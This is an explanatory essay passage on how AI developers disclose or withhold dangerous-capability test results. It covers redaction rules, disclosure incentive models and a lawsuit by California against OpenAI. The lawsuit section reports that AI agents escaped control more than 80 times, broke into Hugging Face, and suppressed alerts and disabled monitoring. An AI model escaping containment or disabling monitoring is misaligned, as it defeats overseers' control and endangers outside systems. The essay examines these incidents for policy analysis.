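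An AI developer could use a public-only rule in the same way, avoiding a higher score by not publishing the break-in. When a result is alarming, even an honest developer would have to choose between publishing too early, which might help attackers, and keeping a score that its own staff believed was wrong.

Excluding unpublished results makes more sense for reassuring results than for alarming ones. Glyphosate's manufacturers wanted regulators to find it safe, and an AI developer usually wants its model to fall below a threshold, so outsiders have good reason to distrust a reassuring result they cannot read. But the farm-worker data were reassuring too, and they came from government scientists who had no product to sell. A better rule would let IARC's panel, or a company's safety staff, ask for important unpublished data and postpone the conclusion until others had checked them.

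The EU chose to require disclosure of unpublished studies rather than exclude them. In March 2019 its General Court overturned EFSA's refusals to release parts of the glyphosate studies. Under a law that took effect in 2021, EFSA publishes the studies that companies submit, except for details it accepts as confidential. Companies and laboratories must also notify EFSA of a study before they start it. If a company later leaves that study out of an application, EFSA will know that it existed and can ask why.

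### What a company may withhold

Even supporters of a disclosure duty would not want a company to publish everything about the practice network, because a full account might include working attacks on software that other organisations use.

Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports are the most detailed on this point. They list four grounds for cutting text from the public version: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to mark every cut and aims to give a short reason for each, although it warns that many reasons will be very general.

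The company with the practice network could use all four grounds and still tell readers a great deal:

| What it withholds | Ground | What it can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| The flaws the model found and the commands it ran | Public safety | How many flaws there were, and whether anyone had known about them |
| How it trained the model | Intellectual property | When it tested the model, and whether safeguards were on |
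| The name of the firm that built the network, which a contract protects | Legal obligations | That an outside firm built the network, and what defences it had |
| The testers' names | Privacy | How many testers took part, and whether they helped the model |

None of these grounds would normally justify hiding the level, the number of attempts or the number of successes, which are the figures readers most need to judge the score.

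However, two of Anthropic's grounds for secrecy are broad. The intellectual property ground includes "other confidential business information", which could cover almost any unfavorable result. The legal ground includes contracts with third parties, so a company could justify secrecy by signing a confidentiality agreement with its testers. Anthropic also says it may have reasons that are not on the list.

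The marks only show where something was cut from the report, so they don't alert readers if staff leave an alarming test out of the draft. Anthropic reduces this danger by promising to report its evaluations and their results for every model that a Risk Report covers. But many internal models fall outside the reports, and readers of the public version would not learn that such a model had been left out.

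Employees can also check what Anthropic redacts. The company shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 of them, and a version with minimal cuts with all staff who have regular clearance. Someone who has read both versions can see whether the company removed a trade secret or something embarrassing. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. They would presumably still have to keep the redacted text confidential, so they could say that a cut was misleading but not quote what it removed. Any outside reviewers Anthropic uses also see nearly all of the text.

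Laws can set similar limits. California's SB 53, for example, lets developers redact text to protect trade secrets and security, but they must keep the unredacted version for five years.

### Between silence and full publication

At minimum, a company that withholds its full test report could publish the risk level and state that internal evidence supports it, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Governments and security teams can act on such a notice, but they cannot tell from it whether the evidence is one lucky break-in or ten careful ones.

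Adding a few figures would help a great deal. For example, the company could report that its model broke into a hardened network in three of eight attempts without human help, and that no earlier model had succeeded. An attacker would learn little from these figures, but a security expert could begin to judge the score. Once the makers of the affected software had fixed the flaws, the company could publish the technical details too.

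A developer could also show the full evidence only to a regulator or an outside reviewer, who would then state publicly whether it supported the risk score. This suits biology, where a detailed account of a successful test could itself be dangerous and no fix will make it safe to publish later. The public has to trust the reviewer, so the arrangement depends on the reviewer's independence and expertise. If the regulator says nothing in public, as with the summaries that California receives, readers learn nothing about any particular score.

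A company can use cryptography to let readers check that it hasn't rewritten the evidence in the meantime. On the day of the break-in, it could run the test report through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Nobody can reconstruct the report from a well-made hash, but if the company releases the report a year later, anyone can run the same function and compare the strings. A match would show that the company had not written or changed the report since that day. The report could still be inaccurate, and the company might not have published hashes for all of its tests.

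### What outsiders can infer from silence

Outsiders may still learn something when a company does not publish a result. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller may be unable to hide bad news by staying silent.

Suppose ten companies each have an accurate danger score for their model, from 1 for the safest to 10 for the most dangerous. They can publish or withhold their scores, but they cannot lie. If all ten withhold their scores, outsiders will assume each model has the average score, 5.5. The companies with scores of 1 to 5 then have a reason to publish, because their models are safer than outsiders assume.

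Only the scores from 6 to 10 are now hidden, and their average is 8, so the companies with 6 and 7 publish as well. The hidden scores then average 9, so the company with 8 publishes, and after that the company with 9. Only the company with 10 is left, and everybody can work out its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, no disclosure duty would be necessary.

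Ronald Dye explained in 1985 why voluntary disclosure often stops before every company has revealed its results. Outsiders may not know whether a company has a result at all, so a company with bad news can stay silent and hope people will assume it never ran the test.

#### An example with numbers

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models pass a dangerous threshold (the numbers are invented), that every test is accurate, and that companies publish all their good results and hide all their bad ones. Outsiders then hear nothing about the 200 dangerous models, either because nobody tested them or because the company hid the result. They also hear nothing about safe models that nobody tested.

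| Share of models tested | Dangerous models with no published result | Safe models with no published result | Chance that a silent company's model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| 70% | 200 | 240 | 45% |
| 95% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 100% |

In general, if companies test a share t of all models, the chance that a model with no reported result is dangerous is 0.2 / (1 − 0.8t). This chance rises as testing becomes more common. Outsiders could learn a lot from a reliable list of the tests each company had run, even without the results. The EU's register of studies provides this kind of list for chemicals.

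A missing result is much weaker evidence of danger if companies also hide good results. Suppose they test 95% of models but keep 30% of the good results secret, perhaps to avoid helping rivals. Then 268 safe models have no published result instead of 40, and the chance that a model without a published result is dangerous falls from 83% to 43%.

If a company never publishes results for a certain kind of model, its silence about one of them is not evidence. For example, OpenAI has not disclosed the level of the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, but it would probably have said nothing about a safe prototype either. A missing result is more informative when the company usually publishes one. If a future OpenAI system card left out AI self-improvement, after years of cards that rated models below High, readers would have reason to ask why.

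A company may also want to publish an alarming result because it makes the model look powerful. Silence from such a company could be reassuring. Outsiders therefore need to know what a company usually publishes and what it stands to gain before they can interpret its silence.

### When a disclosure duty discourages testing

Requiring companies to publish bad results could make their silence easier to interpret. But a company that must disclose whatever it finds has less reason to look, as the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994). He and A. Mitchell Polinsky applied the argument to dangerous products in 2012 and found that the public could sometimes learn more when disclosure was voluntary, because companies would do more research if they could keep quiet about bad findings.

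Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safety test costs a company 2 units. The test has an 80% chance of a good result, which is worth 5 because customers and governments trust the model more. It has a 20% chance of a bad result, which loses the company 25 if it has to disclose it. Outsiders do not penalise a company that publishes nothing, so skipping the test has a payoff of zero.

If the company can hide a bad result, the test is worth 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 on average, so the company runs it. If it must disclose a bad result, the test is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 − 2 = −3 on average, so the company skips it. The disclosure duty, which was meant to reveal dangerous models, then keeps everyone from finding out about them, including the company's own safety staff.

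A duty to test changes the choice. Suppose a regulator charges a company 4 units for releasing an untested model:

| Rule | Value of testing | Value of not testing | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties | 2 | 0 | The company tests and hides bad results |
| Duty to disclose | −3 | 0 | The company does not test |
| Duty to test, with a penalty of 4 | 2 | −4 | The company tests and hides bad results |
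| Both duties, with a penalty of 4 | −3 | −4 | The company tests and publishes bad results |

The penalty must be greater than 3, or the company will prefer to accept it. It need not come from a regulator, because the effect would be the same if customers and governments became so suspicious of untested models that the company lost 4 units. The argument that a disclosure duty discourages testing therefore depends on outsiders treating silence as harmless, and the earlier example shows that they often should not.

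#### Weak tests

A company that must test can still choose a test that is unlikely to find anything. Suppose it picks one that detects only a fifth of dangerous models, also costs 2 units, and looks to outsiders like the stronger test. The chance of a bad result falls from 20% to 4%, and the value of testing rises from −3 to 0.96 × 5 − 0.04 × 25 − 2 = 1.8. The company therefore earns more from the weak test while obeying both duties.

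A duty to test therefore has to specify how good the test must be, including how much time and which tools the testers give the model. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and sharing what it finds. This promise covers both testing and disclosure, but a company could interpret "significant effort" in many ways.

#### Lowering the cost of bad news

Another approach is to reduce the harm that disclosure does to the company. In the example, a company with a duty to disclose gains from testing as long as it loses less than 10 units when a bad result is published. In American aviation, pilots and others can report safety problems confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty. The regulator learns about many problems that pilots would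 otherwise keep to themselves.

An AI regulator could promise not to fine a company for a dangerous capability that it found and promptly reported. The regulator could still punish a company that hid the result or used the model without proper safeguards. A capability found in an isolated test has not yet hurt anyone, which is a reason for leniency, though critics might reasonably object to forgiving a company that had built something dangerous.

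A duty to disclose results probably discourages some AI tests less than others. OpenAI needs to know how well Astra finds software flaws in order to sell it to security teams, so it would run many of those tests under any disclosure rule. A trial of whether novices can make a virus with a model's help has no such commercial use, is expensive, and would mostly bring the developer trouble if the result were alarming. A disclosure duty without a duty to test would therefore do the most damage to this kind of testing.

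### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The dispute between California and OpenAI shows how these incentives work when a company shares information with a state but not with the public. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company on 16 November 2026, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. Most of what follows is allegation, and no court had ruled on it when he sued.

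In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to the office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

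IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) pointed out that the figure counts 80 cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be a break-in at a government website, or an agent that briefly reached the internet and did nothing. Without descriptions of the incidents, readers cannot tell how many were serious.

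Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. If that is true, even the regulator received an incident count without most of the evidence behind it.

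OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in was "extensive and transparent" (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), citing its technical reports, the independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its new process for identifying misbehaviour. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to.

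OpenAI could have published a lot and still withheld most of the incidents. It introduced its voluntary disclosure process in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with the six reports of 16 September. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* noted that the company had promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". By that standard, OpenAI should eventually publish most of the 80 cases or explain why it left them out. Some may still have been under investigation in November, since the process allows more time for complicated cases. But Reuters also reported that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

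Although the suit is not about risk levels, some of the unpublished incidents may be relevant to a risk score. An agent's escape is evidence of cybersecurity capability as well as bad behaviour if it broke through well-built defences, but only weak evidence of capability if someone had left a connection open. OpenAI could help readers by publishing a table of all 80 incidents, with the date, the model, the defences involved and whether the incident affected any official score. The table would not need to reveal how any of the attacks worked.

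The number also illustrates Shavell's problem. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more losses of control than one that hardly looks, so a count of 80 at OpenAI and five at a rival could reflect better detection at OpenAI. If only high counts lead to lawsuits, other developers will have less reason to search their records. OpenAI's own count may be too low. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

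But California is also suing OpenAI for poor monitoring. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If a court held OpenAI liable for this, the ruling would work much like the penalty for not testing in the example above, because a developer could no longer protect itself by knowing less.

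The fines alone might not change anyone's behaviour. IBTimes UK reported that the state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. A court could count the violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The court order the state seeks on how OpenAI tests its models could matter more, especially if it required the company to monitor every test and report what it found.
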